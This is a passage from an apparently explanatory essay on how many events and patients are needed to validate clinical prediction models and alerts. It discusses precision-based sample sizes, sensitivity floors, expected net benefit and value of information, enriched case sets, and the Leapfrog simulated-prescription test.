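|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 1.0 | 909 (16) | 0.22 | 423 (182) |
| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 9,835 (177) | 0.3 | 949 (408) |
| C-statistic | 0.1 | 5,125 (92) | 0.1 | 347 (149) |
| Net benefit, as a share of its maximum | 0.2 | 6,443 (116) | 0.2 | 407 (175) |

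The slope determines the size of both tests. The heart-valve test needs 177 events, although the model's developers had only 56. The COVID-19 test needs more than twice as many events but only a tenth as many patients, because deterioration was common.

Riley and colleagues also simulated repeated studies of different sizes for the COVID-19 test and looked at how far the calibration curves spread. With 949 patients, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 100 events (233 patients), it varied by 20 to 25 points. Narrowing the target for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would have raised the requirement to 2,137 patients, for a spread of about 5 to 10 points. They thought so small a gain would be difficult to justify, so testers can also use the method to decide when a test set is large enough.

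### How many events sensitivity needs

Many alerts only fire or stay silent, so the people who buy them ask about sensitivity. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, extended the method to sensitivity and the other measures that depend on a threshold. Their 2024 preprint gives the derivation by Whittle and colleagues in full, and it is short. Write Se for the sensitivity that the tester expects. Its standard error is the one in the Wald formula:

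SE = √[Se × (1 − Se) ÷ number of events]

The number of events is the number of patients times the event rate. Substituting that and solving for N gives

N = Se × (1 − Se) ÷ (event rate × SE²)

Whittle and colleagues generally suggest an interval no wider than 0.10. At that width, the standard error is 0.10 ÷ 3.92, or 0.0255. For an expected sensitivity of 80%, the number of events needed is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0255², or 246. A hospital would need about 12,300 patients to find 246 events at an event rate of 2%, and about 49,200 at a rate of 0.5%.

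| Expected sensitivity | Events needed | Patients at an event rate of 2% | Patients at an event rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 19,250 | 77,000 |
| 80% | 246 | 12,300 | 49,200 |
| 90% | 139 | 6,950 | 27,800 |
| 95% | 73 | 3,650 | 14,600 |
| 98.8% | 19 | 950 | 3,800 |

Fewer events are required when the expected sensitivity is higher, so a vendor who overestimates sensitivity will plan too small a test. A vendor who expects 95% sensitivity would plan for 73 events. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the confidence interval from those 73 events would be about 18 percentage points wide, nearly twice the target.

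The problem is worse in the last row of the table, which comes from the COVID-19 model. Its expected sensitivity is 98.8% if it flags every patient with a predicted risk above 10%. Whittle and colleagues calculate that 42 patients are enough to estimate that sensitivity to within an interval 10 percentage points wide. At an event rate of 43%, 42 patients include about 18 events (the published table rounds up to 19). At the expected sensitivity, the model has an 80% chance of detecting all 18. The exact confidence interval for 18 of 18 runs from 81.5% to 100%, almost twice as wide as planned.

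The formula is inaccurate because it is based on the Wald interval, which fails when sensitivity is near 100%. An exact interval no wider than ten percentage points requires 36 events if the alert detects all of them, and 54 if it misses one.

Whittle and colleagues warn about this weakness. They report that they repeated the calculation with the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data, and again got 42 patients. That looks like a mistake, because with 18 events the Agresti-Coull formula printed in their paper gives an interval about 28 points wide, part of it above 100%. Narrowing the interval to ten points takes roughly 60 events, or 140 patients. The figure of 42, which also appears in the preprint, is too low to use for planning a test.

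Their better answer is that a small requirement for one measure rarely matters, because the calibration slope will usually require many more patients. In their example, the slope requires 949 patients with 408 events, and a test of that size would put the sensitivity between about 97.7% and 99.9%.

However, this answer depends on the software producing a predicted risk. A rule that fires whenever a doctor prescribes ibuprofen with warfarin has no predicted risks to calibrate, and neither does a language model that only answers yes or no. For such alerts, the sensitivity calculation may be the only one that sets the number of events, and vendors are also likely to describe these alerts as almost perfect. Testers who expect a sensitivity above about 95% should use the exact interval to plan the test.

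### Passing an acceptance floor

Some testers want a pass-or-fail decision more than an estimate. They set a minimum sensitivity in advance, and the alert passes only if the lower limit of its confidence interval is above that minimum. This is stricter than requiring only the measured sensitivity to be above the minimum, because the measured value must exceed it by enough to allow for chance error.

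Suppose the floor is 80% and the test has 30 events. If the alert misses one event, the exact lower limit is 82.8% and it passes, but if it misses two, the limit falls to 77.9% and it fails.

| True sensitivity | Chance of catching at least 29 of 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 55% |
| 98% | 88% |

The first row shows that an alert with a true sensitivity of only 80% almost never passes, so the test protects patients well. But an alert with a true sensitivity of 90%, well above the floor, fails more than four times in five. A failure on 30 events is therefore weak evidence against an alert.

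Statisticians call the chance that a good enough alert passes the power of the test, and they commonly aim for 80% or 90%. If f is the floor and t is the true sensitivity, the number of events needed for 90% power is approximately

events = [1.96 × √(f(1 − f)) + 1.28 × √(t(1 − t))]² ÷ (t − f)²

For a floor of 80%, this formula gives about 50 events if the true sensitivity is 95%, about 137 if it is 90%, and 617 if it is 85%. The difference between the floor and the true sensitivity matters most, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

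Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software that examines an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. They required the exact lower confidence limits for both sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80%, though they give no clinical reason in their methods for choosing that threshold. Earlier studies had led them to expect at least 85% on both measures, and they needed 617 patients with the condition to reach their planned 90% power.

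The researchers expected to find the condition in 5% to 10% of patients, so they needed between 6,170 and 12,340 records. They collected 16,000 from four American institutions to allow for recordings that the software could not use. Of these, 13,960 were usable, and they included 1,096 events. The software passed, with a sensitivity of 84.5% (interval 82.2% to 86.6%) and a specificity of 83.6% (interval 82.9% to 84.2%). If it had caught 25 of 30 events, almost the same sensitivity, the lower limit for sensitivity would have been about 65%.

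The pass applies only to recordings that the software accepted. It rejected 2,040 of the 16,000, mostly because of a filter setting on the machines that made them. When Carter and colleagues counted every rejected recording as an error, sensitivity fell to 76.5%, and its whole interval (74.0% to 78.9%) was below the floor. They call this result "robust", but a hospital whose machines use the wrong filter setting would probably disagree.

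A much smaller study, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program* (Hirata, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), used a floor in another way. It tested software that estimates from endoscope photographs how deep an early stomach cancer has grown. Doctors can remove a cancer through the endoscope if it is confined to the stomach's inner lining, but a deeper one generally needs surgery. The event was a cancer confined to the lining, so a miss could lead to unnecessary surgery. Hirata and colleagues set the floor for sensitivity at 75% because earlier studies had reported diagnostic performance of roughly 70% to 90% and they wanted the software to be at least comparable.

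The team expected a sensitivity of 85% and calculated that they needed at least 68 events for the lower limit of the Wilson interval to exceed 75%. That calculation did not account for power. With 68 events, the software had to detect at least 58, and if its true sensitivity were 85%, it would do so only 56% of the time. The team doubled the number of events to 136, partly to make the analysis more robust, which raised the chance of passing to about 84%. The software then detected 124 of the 136, a sensitivity of 91.2% with an interval from 85.2% to 94.9%, well above the 75% threshold.

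Hirata and colleagues conclude that the program is useful, but they set no minimum specificity. The program misclassified 23 of the 68 deeper cancers as shallow, a specificity of 66.2%. A program that classified every cancer as shallow would have caught all 136 shallow cancers and passed the sensitivity requirement with a higher score. An alert that fires for every patient would also pass any test of sensitivity alone, so a minimum sensitivity means little unless it is paired, as in Carter and colleagues' study, with a minimum specificity or a limit on false alerts.

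Riley and colleagues advise against choosing the size of a validation by its power, since a test can have plenty of power and still give an imprecise estimate. For example, an alert with a true sensitivity of 95% has a 91% chance of being shown to exceed a floor of 50% with ten events. Even if it catches all ten, the hospital has learned only that the alert's sensitivity is probably above 69%. The objection is fair when the floor is low, but when the floor is close to the expected sensitivity, as in the electrocardiogram study, power requires more events than precision does. A planner could calculate both numbers and use the larger.

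### Arbitrary targets and rare events

Critics can object that these minimums rest on an arbitrary choice of interval width. Nobody has shown that an interval should be ten points wide rather than eight or fifteen. Riley, Snell and Whittle all describe the target as subjective, and their examples show how much it affects the required sample size. At an event rate of 10%, a width of 0.2 for the observed/expected ratio requires 3,461 patients, while a width of 0.7 requires 294. The target for the calibration slope was 0.2 for heart valves and 0.3 for COVID-19. If the heart-valve test had also used 0.3, the slope would have required only about 4,400 patients, and the minimum would have been the 6,443 required for net benefit.

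The assumed spread of predicted risks affects the required sample size just as much. For the heart-valve model, Riley and colleagues calculated a requirement of 9,835 patients when they matched the published chart as closely as they could. The requirement was 4,555 when they assumed a bell curve judged from the chart by eye, and 17,049 when they worked only from the model's C-statistic.

A tester can therefore reach a convenient number, whether on purpose or not. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of Kawasaki disease (a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart), used pmvalsampsize to calculate a minimum of 330 patients and 33 events. It had 43 events and so met its requirement. The sensitivity was 62.8% (27 of 43), with a Wilson interval of 48% to 76%. The inputs to the calculation also conflict. The assumed predictions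 average a risk of about 46%, but only 9.7% of the patients had the event. Riley and colleagues warn specifically that the two have to match.

Still, anyone can find that error because the study reported its inputs. A hospital that tests an alert on whatever ten cases it has available also accepts an interval up to about 60 percentage points wide, but without stating or justifying that width. Writing down a target width beforehand doesn't make it correct, but it lets other people challenge it. The best reason for choosing a particular width would be that a wider interval could change what the hospital does. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) moves toward this kind of justification by including the expected gain in net benefit from a larger validation.

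The other common objection is that enough patients can't be collected when events are rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 study of ovarian cancer surgery, estimated how many patients would be needed to validate a future model of surgical risk. The estimate was about 400 for an outcome that affects half the patients, but 18,839 for death after surgery, which affects 2%, and few surgical departments could collect that many.

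Much of that figure comes from the study's target of an interval width of 0.2 for the observed/expected ratio, which it applied to every outcome. Riley and colleagues allowed a width of 1.0 for heart valves, because when an event is rare, even a large error in the ratio is a small error in absolute risk. At that width, the ratio would require only about 820 surgical patients. The C-statistic would then set the minimum, at about 5,300 patients for a model with a C-statistic of 0.7. That is still a lot of operations, but several hospitals could pool them.

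Riley and colleagues recommend pooling, and electronic records have made it much easier. Carter and colleagues got their 1,096 events from existing records, without recruiting patients. Pooling is harder when a clinician has to read each chart to decide whether the event happened. In the Australian study of drug interactions, about one in 200 potential interactions harmed a patient, the 0.5% in the table above. At five minutes each, reviewing 49,200 cases would take 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Some testers avoid this by filling the test set with known events, which reduces the number of charts to review but not the number of events needed.

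When a tester can't get more data, the same formulas can be used in reverse to calculate the precision to expect from the patients available. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts suicide after self-harm, did this with an expected event rate of 0.6%. It calculated that 16,130 people, with about 97 events, should give a calibration slope between 0.8 and 1.2 and a C-statistic between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper presented these figures as a description of what the study could show, not as a target.

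Other studies publish results from a small test with a warning. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model*, a 2026 study of intravenous catheter failure, had 48 events in its external validation and says that the limited count "warrants caution". The warning is honest, but readers get it only after the study is over. A hospital with 1,000 stays and an event rate of 1% can calculate before it starts that the interval around a sensitivity of 80% will be about 50 points wide, and can work on getting records from other hospitals instead.

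## The case for deciding by expected benefit

While a hospital waits for records from elsewhere, its alert must be either on or off, and either choice affects patients. Some statisticians and health economists therefore argue that the hospital should choose the option with the higher expected benefit on current evidence, even if the confidence interval is very wide, rather than ask whether the test was large enough.

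Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, made this argument about new health technologies. Under the usual rule, a new treatment replaces the old one only if its advantage is statistically significant. If the new treatment looks better but the difference is not significant, patients stay on the one that is probably worse. A statistician's commentary on the paper, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), gives the reasons for rejecting this rule. Nobody can put off the choice, a mistake is as bad in one direction as in the other, and it does not matter which option is current practice.

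Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian value-of-information analysis*, separate the question of which option to use today from whether to collect more evidence. They hold that uncertainty is "irrelevant to treatment choice" but essential to deciding on further research. Their example was donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial had lasted only 24 weeks, so they relied on a survey of 13 clinical experts for the duration of the drug's effect.

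NICE advises Britain's health service on which treatments to fund. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial*, a 2025 paper, economic evaluations for NICE are based on which option has the larger net benefit, not on statistical significance.

### Net benefit and the threshold

The formula for an alert's net benefit is

net benefit = sensitivity × event rate − w × (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)

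The weight w is the harm of one false alert relative to the benefit of catching one event. Having no alert has a net benefit of zero. Alerting for every patient has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, and its net benefit is usually a large negative number when events are rare.

The weight comes from a threshold, t, the lowest risk of the event at which a clinician would think it worth acting. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, repeat the derivation that Vickers and Elkin published in 2006. Suppose the threshold is 5%. For patients whose risk is exactly 5%, the clinician doesn't mind whether to act or not. Among 100 such patients, 5 will have the event and 95 will not. If acting on all 100 is no better and no worse than acting on none, the benefit of catching 5 events equals the harm of 95 false alerts,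 so one event is worth 19 false alerts. In general,

w = t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, which some doctors use for prescribing statins to prevent heart disease, one event is worth nine false alerts.

For a well-calibrated risk score, this threshold is the predicted risk at which the alert should fire. A fixed rule doesn't produce a predicted risk, but the hospital can still decide how many false alerts it would accept for each event caught. Under the formula, an alert is better than no alert exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold.

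### A choice that ten events can settle

Suppose the hospital knows from thousands of past patients that the ward with 10,000 stays has an event rate of 1% and that the alert has a specificity of 95%. It sets the threshold at 5%, which means that 19 false alerts cancel out the benefit of catching one event. The alert will fire falsely in 495 stays, cancelling out the benefit of catching about 26 events. There will be 100 events, so the alert is worth having if its sensitivity is above about 26%.

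The hospital tests the alert on ten events, and it catches eight. The exact confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%, entirely above the 26% needed to break even. Even at 44%, the alert would catch 44 of every 100 events, and its drawbacks would offset the benefit of catching 26, leaving a net gain equivalent to 18 events caught. An alert with a sensitivity of only 26% would catch eight or more out of ten in about one test in 1,800.

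So ten events are enough to choose between this alert and no alert, though not to claim that the alert catches 80% of events.

The choice depends on the other numbers being right. If the event rate were 0.5%, there would be half as many events to catch and almost as many false alerts, so the break-even sensitivity would rise to 52%. That is inside the interval, so the same test result would no longer be enough to make the choice.

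### Updating a prior belief

When the interval includes the break-even point, the hospital needs an expected sensitivity, which is the average of its possible values weighted by how plausible each one is. If the event rate and specificity are fixed, each extra percentage point of sensitivity adds the same amount to the net benefit, so the choice depends only on this average.

Like the Jeffreys interval, the calculation is Bayesian and starts from an assumption made before the test, called a prior. The usual prior for a sensitivity is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which work like a imaginary events that the alert caught and b that it missed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the example of an expert who puts a rate at 30% and feels about as sure as if that estimate came from ten people. The expert's prior is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7. If the alert then catches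 x of n real events, the hospital adds the real counts to the imaginary ones:

- the new distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a + x and b + n − x
- its mean, the expected sensitivity, is (a + x) ÷ (a + b + n)

Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every sensitivity from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2024) describes software that uses this prior by default. After a score of 10 of 10, the expected sensitivity is 11 ÷ 12, or 91.7%. A hospital that had read about the alert's performance elsewhere might prefer a prior equivalent to 20 cases at 80% sensitivity, with a = 16 and b = 4. The same score then gives an expected sensitivity of 26 ÷ 30, or 86.7%.

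A prior with no imaginary cases fails after a perfect score, although it may look like the most objective choice. When b is zero and there are no misses, the calculation leaves no uncertainty, which is the same false certainty that the bootstrap gives. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest using the uniform prior instead.

### Supporting a choice and supporting a claim

After 10 of 10, the expected sensitivity differs by only five percentage points between the two priors, but the probability that the true sensitivity exceeds 90% is 69% with the uniform prior and only 33% with the other. With either prior, the sensitivity is almost certainly above 26%, so the hospital would switch on the alert.

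If the alert catches 8 of 10 test events, a uniform prior gives an expected sensitivity of 75%. The probability that the alert is better than nothing is 99.98%, and the probability that its sensitivity is at least 80% is 38%. The hospital would again be right to use the alert, but a claim that it catches at least 80% of events would more likely be false than true.

A claim about an alert's sensitivity needs more evidence than one hospital's decision to use the alert, because the person making the claim doesn't know what other people will use it for. A hospital deciding for itself knows its own event rate and threshold, but a vendor reports the same sensitivity to many hospitals. One with a threshold of 15% would need a sensitivity above 87% on this ward for the alert to be worth having, so it would need to know whether the sensitivity was closer to 75% or 90%.

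Claxton and colleagues also proposed a way to judge claims. American law had begun to require "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health-economic claims, without specifying how much. Under their proposal, a claim counts as substantiated once further evidence would cost more to collect than it is worth. This works for a claim that a drug is worth its price, because that is really a claim about a choice, but it does not work for a claim about sensitivity. On the ward, further testing would have almost no value for choosing between this alert and none, yet a claim of 80% sensitivity would still be unsupported.

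### When the interval includes the break-even point

At other thresholds, a result of 8 of 10 makes the choice harder or changes the answer. The last column of this table shows the expected number of events caught per 10,000 stays, minus the harm of false alerts, if the hospital starts from a uniform prior.

| Threshold | False alerts worth one event | Break-even sensitivity | Expected net gain |
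|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 10% | 65 |
| 5% | 19 | 26% | 49 |
| 10% | 9 | 55% | 20 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 87% | −12 |

A tester and a decision theorist would disagree about cases like the third row. The interval from 44% to 97% includes the break-even point of 55%, so a tester who requires the lower limit to be above that point would leave the alert off. A decision theorist would switch it on, because it has a 93% probability of being better than no alert and the expected gain is 20 events. Deciding by expected benefit does not justify switching on every alert that might work. In the last row, the decision theorist would also leave the alert off, although the interval includes sensitivities that would make it worthwhile.

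Whether to follow the decision theorist in the third row depends partly on attitudes to risk. Cruz and Korthauer don't take sides. They point out that waiting harms patients if the option that looks better really is better, but that replacing current care too early can impose unrecoverable costs on patients and hospitals. A risk-averse hospital might reasonably want more than 93%.

One reply is that a hospital makes many such choices. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* notes that decision theory takes other independent projects into account, so the risks can be pooled. A hospital that always chose the higher expected benefit would make some mistakes, but over dozens of alerts its patients should do better than under a rule that favours the status quo. The reply is weaker when a single decision covers a whole country, or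 when many alerts share the same flaw.

Later work at Claxton's university, reported in the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, has narrowed the original argument by examining when to withhold a technology that looks worthwhile. One reason to withhold it is that widespread use would make valuable research harder to do. Another is that adoption would commit money that nobody could recover if the technology turned out badly. The second problem is usually modest for alerts, since a hospital can turn one off in minutes and loses mainly what it spent on installation and training.

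### What more data would be worth

The width of the interval matters again when the hospital decides whether to keep testing. In the row with the 10% threshold, the probability is about 6.5% that the sensitivity is below 55%, in which case the alert does more harm than good. If the hospital knew the exact sensitivity, it would avoid using the alert in that case. Averaged over all possible values, this knowledge would be worth 0.43 events per 10,000 stays. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information, and no study can be worth more.

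A real study gives imperfect information, and its worth is the expected value of sample information:

value of a study = expected net benefit if the hospital chooses after seeing the new data − expected net benefit if it chooses now

Testing ten more events would change the hospital's decision only if the alert caught three or fewer of them, which would lower the expected sensitivity below 55%. The probability of that is about 2.4%, and the testing would raise the expected benefit by about 0.05 events per 10,000 stays. If the hospital kept the alert off while it watched 1,000 new stays to find those ten events, it would give up an expected gain of two events. It would do better to take the cases from old records or collect them while the alert is in use.

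More data can also be very valuable. Sadatsafavi and colleagues studied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 500 American patients, of whom 43 died. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, further information had no value because the 43 deaths were already enough to establish that the model was worth using. At a threshold of 2%, the choice between using the model and treating every patient as high-risk was very close. The model missed 2 of the 43 deaths but spared 147 survivors a false alarm. At that threshold, one missed death counts as much as 49 false alarms, so avoiding 147 false alarms offsets exactly three missed deaths, and one more miss would have produced a tie.

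Perfect information at that threshold was worth 0.00125 deaths caught per patient. That is less than one death a year for a hospital that sees 500 heart attacks annually, but about 1,000 a year across the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States. A further study of 1,000 patients would be expected to achieve about 800 of that national total, and enrolling more than 4,000 would add little. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a large study for a national guideline panel but no study for a single hospital.

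### Sample sizes for the COVID-19 model

Riley, whose precision targets set the sample sizes in the previous section, later co-wrote *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* with Sadatsafavi and others. It proposes planning tests by optimality assurance, which is the probability that the option with the highest net benefit in the test will really be the best one. The calculation is a simulation:

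1. Draw a possible truth about the model's performance from the prior.
2. Work out which option is best if that is the truth.
3. Simulate a test of the planned size and note which option comes out ahead.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the winner of the test was the best option.

Ten events can give high assurance when the choice is easy. If the ward's break-even sensitivity is 55% and the alert's true sensitivity is 80%, the alert will catch at least 6 of the 10 events in 97% of tests, and the hospital will rightly use it. If the true sensitivity is 50%, the hospital should leave the alert off, but 38% of tests will favor using it. The loss from that mistake is only 5 events per 10,000 stays. Optimality assurance still counts it as a full error, while the value of information weights each error by the size of the loss, so the value of information is the better guide to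 how much testing is worthwhile.

The paper's case study again uses the model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. In this scenario, the model has not yet been tested in London, and results from eight other British regions serve as the prior. The threshold is 20%, which corresponds to four false alarms for each event.

| Rule | C-statistic | Observed/expected ratio | Calibration slope | Net benefit |
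|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley's method, with fixed assumptions | 359 | 425 | 1,056 | 149 |
| Same target widths on average, with uncertain assumptions | 351 | 430 | 1,064 | not calculated |
| 90% assurance | 399 | 522 | 1,181 | 306 |

All the figures are numbers of patients. For the first three measures, 90% assurance means a 90% chance that the interval will be no wider than the target. For net benefit, it means a 90% chance of identifying the best option. (The first row differs from Riley and colleagues' own figures for this model, presumably because the inputs differed.)

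The paper recommends 522 patients, which means dropping the target for the calibration slope. Increasing the number to 1,181 would more than double the size of the study for an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8%. In simulations with 522 patients, the errors in the calibration curve were mostly below ten percentage points. The paper calls this judgement subjective.

These numbers are lower than the precision targets require but still substantial. At an event rate of 43%, 522 patients include about 223 events, and the 306 needed for net benefit alone include about 131. The main alternative to the model here was probably treating every patient as high-risk, which is reasonable when 43% of patients deteriorate and the threshold is 20%. Ten events were enough on the ward because the alert only had to be better than no alert, and that standard was easy to meet.

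### Priors, rivals and thresholds

Critics worry that with so few events, the prior may decide the result, and sometimes it does. Suppose the ward already has an alert with the same specificity and a known sensitivity of 70%, and a new one detects 8 of 10 events. A uniform prior gives the new alert an expected sensitivity of 75%, so the hospital should switch. A sceptic's prior, equivalent to 20 events at 60% sensitivity, gives 66.7%, so the hospital should keep the old one. The choice therefore depends on the prior, and anyone who reports only one prior conceals that.

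When the alternative is no alert and the threshold is 5%, the prior hardly matters. A sceptic who added 20 imaginary events, all missed, would estimate sensitivity at 8 of 30, or 26.7%, which is still just above the break-even point. A hospital can check any choice by repeating the calculation with a prior that a reasonable doubter would accept. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations* also defends priors on principle. In its case study, the earlier evidence about the event rate was worth 281 patients, and current practice is to discard such evidence once the new data arrive. Using it is sensible when it comes from several regions and anyone can inspect it, but a prior that the vendor supplies deserves much less weight.

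Comparing the alert with nothing can also overstate its benefit, because clinicians catch some events without it. If they had already started treating six of the eight patients before the alert fired, the alert added only two detections among ten events, or 20%. This is below the break-even point of 26%, but the interval runs from 3% to 56%, so the true figure could be on either side. Sensitivity measured on stored records does not account for this earlier treatment unless the tester also checks when treatment began.

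The threshold is a value judgement, and a doctor, a nurse and a patient may each choose a different one. But any hospital that switches on an alert has accepted some number of false alerts for each event caught, even if nobody wrote that number down. Staff also don't have to agree on an exact threshold. After a result of 8 of 10 on this ward, the alert has a positive expected net benefit at any threshold up to about 13%, so those who favour 3% and those who favour 10% would make the same choice. They do need to fix the acceptable range before the test, because a vendor with a weak alert could easily find a low threshold at which it looks useful. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* lists recommending thresholds on the basis of the results as an error.

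### Harm from silent alerts

The formula's most serious omission is probably the harm an alert can cause when it misses an event. The formula treats a missed event as no worse than the same event on a ward with no alert, which is true only if clinicians remain as watchful as before. Suppose the true sensitivity is 44%, the lower limit after detecting 8 of 10 test events. The alert then misses 56 of the 100 events on the ward. If clinicians would have noticed a third of those themselves but now miss them because they rely on the alert, the loss cancels the net gain of 18 events. At the expected sensitivity of 75%, the alert misses 25 events, and it would still have a net benefit if clinicians overlooked all of them.

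Decision theorists can reply that this harm belongs in the calculation. Cruz and Korthauer mention that an analyst can subtract a penalty specific to one option, known as a test harm. This penalty is hard to quantify because a test on past records can't show how clinicians will behave once they have the alert. The hospital can influence that behaviour somewhat through what it tells them. Staff who hear that the alert "catches 80% of cases" have more reason to relax than staff who hear that it caught eight of the ten cases tested so far.

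## The case for testing on selected and written cases

If a dangerous event occurs in one of every 5,000 stays, a hospital with 10,000 stays a year will see about two a year, so it would need about five years to collect ten events and fifty years to collect 100. In the meantime, patients would go without an alert that might have helped them. Many testers therefore use archived records of past events or write cases about fictional patients who face the dangers that the alert should catch.

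Holtman, Berger and colleagues give an example from general practice in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. About 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic stomach or bowel symptoms have inflammatory bowel disease, so a study of 6,146 such children should include about 61 cases. If a test detected 49 of those 61, its sensitivity would be 80%, with an interval from 70% to 90%. To get that 20-point interval, the study would have to put all 6,146 children through both the test and a full diagnosis.

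### Enriched test sets

Testers enrich a test set by including more events than would occur naturally, such as 100 stays with sepsis and 100 without. This doesn't by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, because each is measured within a single group. Testers still have to choose representative cases within each group, since a set full of obvious cases would make the alert look better than it is.

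Positive predictive value measured on selected cases does not apply in clinical use, because it depends on the proportion of cases with the condition, which the testers chose. If an alert has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, its positive predictive value is 90% when half the cases have the condition, but about 8% when 1% do.

| | Enriched set: 100 events, 100 others | Ordinary ward: 100 events, 9,900 others |
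|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 10 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 100, or 90% | 90 of 1,080, or 8.3% |

Clinicians who had read that 90% of alerts were right would get 11 false alerts for every true one. The tester can correct the figure by putting the ward's event rate into the formula for positive predictive value, or by weighting the records. With weighting, each false alert counts 99 times, because the 100 stays without an event represent 9,900.

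The weighting also magnifies chance errors. With ten false alerts among 100 stays without an event, the exact interval for the false-alert rate runs from about 5% to 18%. Even if the sensitivity were known to be 90%, the corrected predictive value could be anywhere from 5% to 16%. With 100 false alerts among 1,000 such stays, the range would narrow to between 7% and 10%. Stays without an event are easy to find, so testers should usually include many more of them than a half-and-half set would.

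### Choosing records without losing the rates

To weight the records, the tester has to know how many stays each one represents. Researchers know this when they use what Holtman and colleagues call a nested case-control design, in which they start from a defined group of patients, take all the events and draw a random sample of the rest. If they collect events from a specialist centre and other patients from somewhere else, they have no weights and must take an event rate from another source.

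That design requires someone to establish first which patients had the event. For alerts, this is often the slowest part, because software can run through 10,000 old records overnight but clinicians need months to read them. A two-phase design avoids much of the reading. The tester runs the alert on every record, and clinicians then review all the stays in which it fired and a random sample of those in which it did not.

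On the imaginary ward in the first section, the alert fired in 575 of 10,000 stays and caught 80 of the 100 events. If clinicians review those 575 stays and 1,000 of the 9,425 stays without an alert, they should find about two missed events, each of which represents 9.4 missed events in the full set.

| Missed events found in the sample | Estimated missed events on the ward | Estimated sensitivity |
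|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 19 | 81% |
| 4 | 38 | 68% |

The chance of finding none is about 11%, and of finding four about 10%. The hospital has avoided 84% of the chart review, but its sensitivity estimate now depends on a couple of patients.

A hospital that only wants to know whether a new alert is better than its old one can review even fewer patients. Holtman and colleagues describe a design in which both tests run on every patient and clinicians review only those flagged by at least one. If the new alert catches 80 events and the old one 70, the new one catches 14% more, although nobody knows how many events both missed.

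Testers can also take extra patients from a group in which the event is common, such as the elderly. They then have to assume that the alert works equally well in everyone else. Holtman and colleagues warn that evidence for this assumption is often lacking, and that tests are sometimes more sensitive where the disease is more likely.

### Simulated prescriptions in hospital systems

Written cases need no patients. In 2024, almost 3,000 American hospitals took a test that uses such cases, run by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospitals. The test checks whether a hospital's ordering system warns prescribers about dangerous drug orders. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the test's designers based the orders on real incidents in which patients suffered serious harm or died.

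The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) set out the procedure (CPOE stands for computerized physician order entry):

1. The hospital downloads 9 to 13 fictional patients and enters their ages, diagnoses and laboratory results into its own record system, or an exact copy of it.
2. A clinician who regularly prescribes there signs the test orders one at a time, notes any warning and cancels the order.
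3. The hospital submits the answers and gets its score immediately. It must wait 120 days before trying again.

The score is the share of orders that triggered the correct warning, excluding orders the system could not accept. To meet the standard in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital's system must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. The Leapfrog Group (2026) reports that 66% of hospitals met its order-entry standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025.

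In the first round, adult hospitals entered 50 orders, each of which would have harmed the patient (Leapfrog Group, 2010), so a system that warned about everything would have scored 100%. The current version includes some orders that should draw no warning, and a hospital that reports warnings for them gets "Incomplete Evaluation" instead of a score. This check catches careless or dishonest answers, but it doesn't measure how many false alerts clinicians see in a normal week.

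The simulation has shown that a drug-warning database can score much lower in hospitals than it does with every alert switched on, a problem that vendors' own tests could not find. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, used the simulation on Medi-Span, a commercial database. The team included employees of its maker, Wolters Kluwer. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals that had installed it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%.

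| Type of order | Medi-Span as supplied | Average hospital using it, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Dangerous drug interaction | 100% | 78% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal | 100% | 81.2% |

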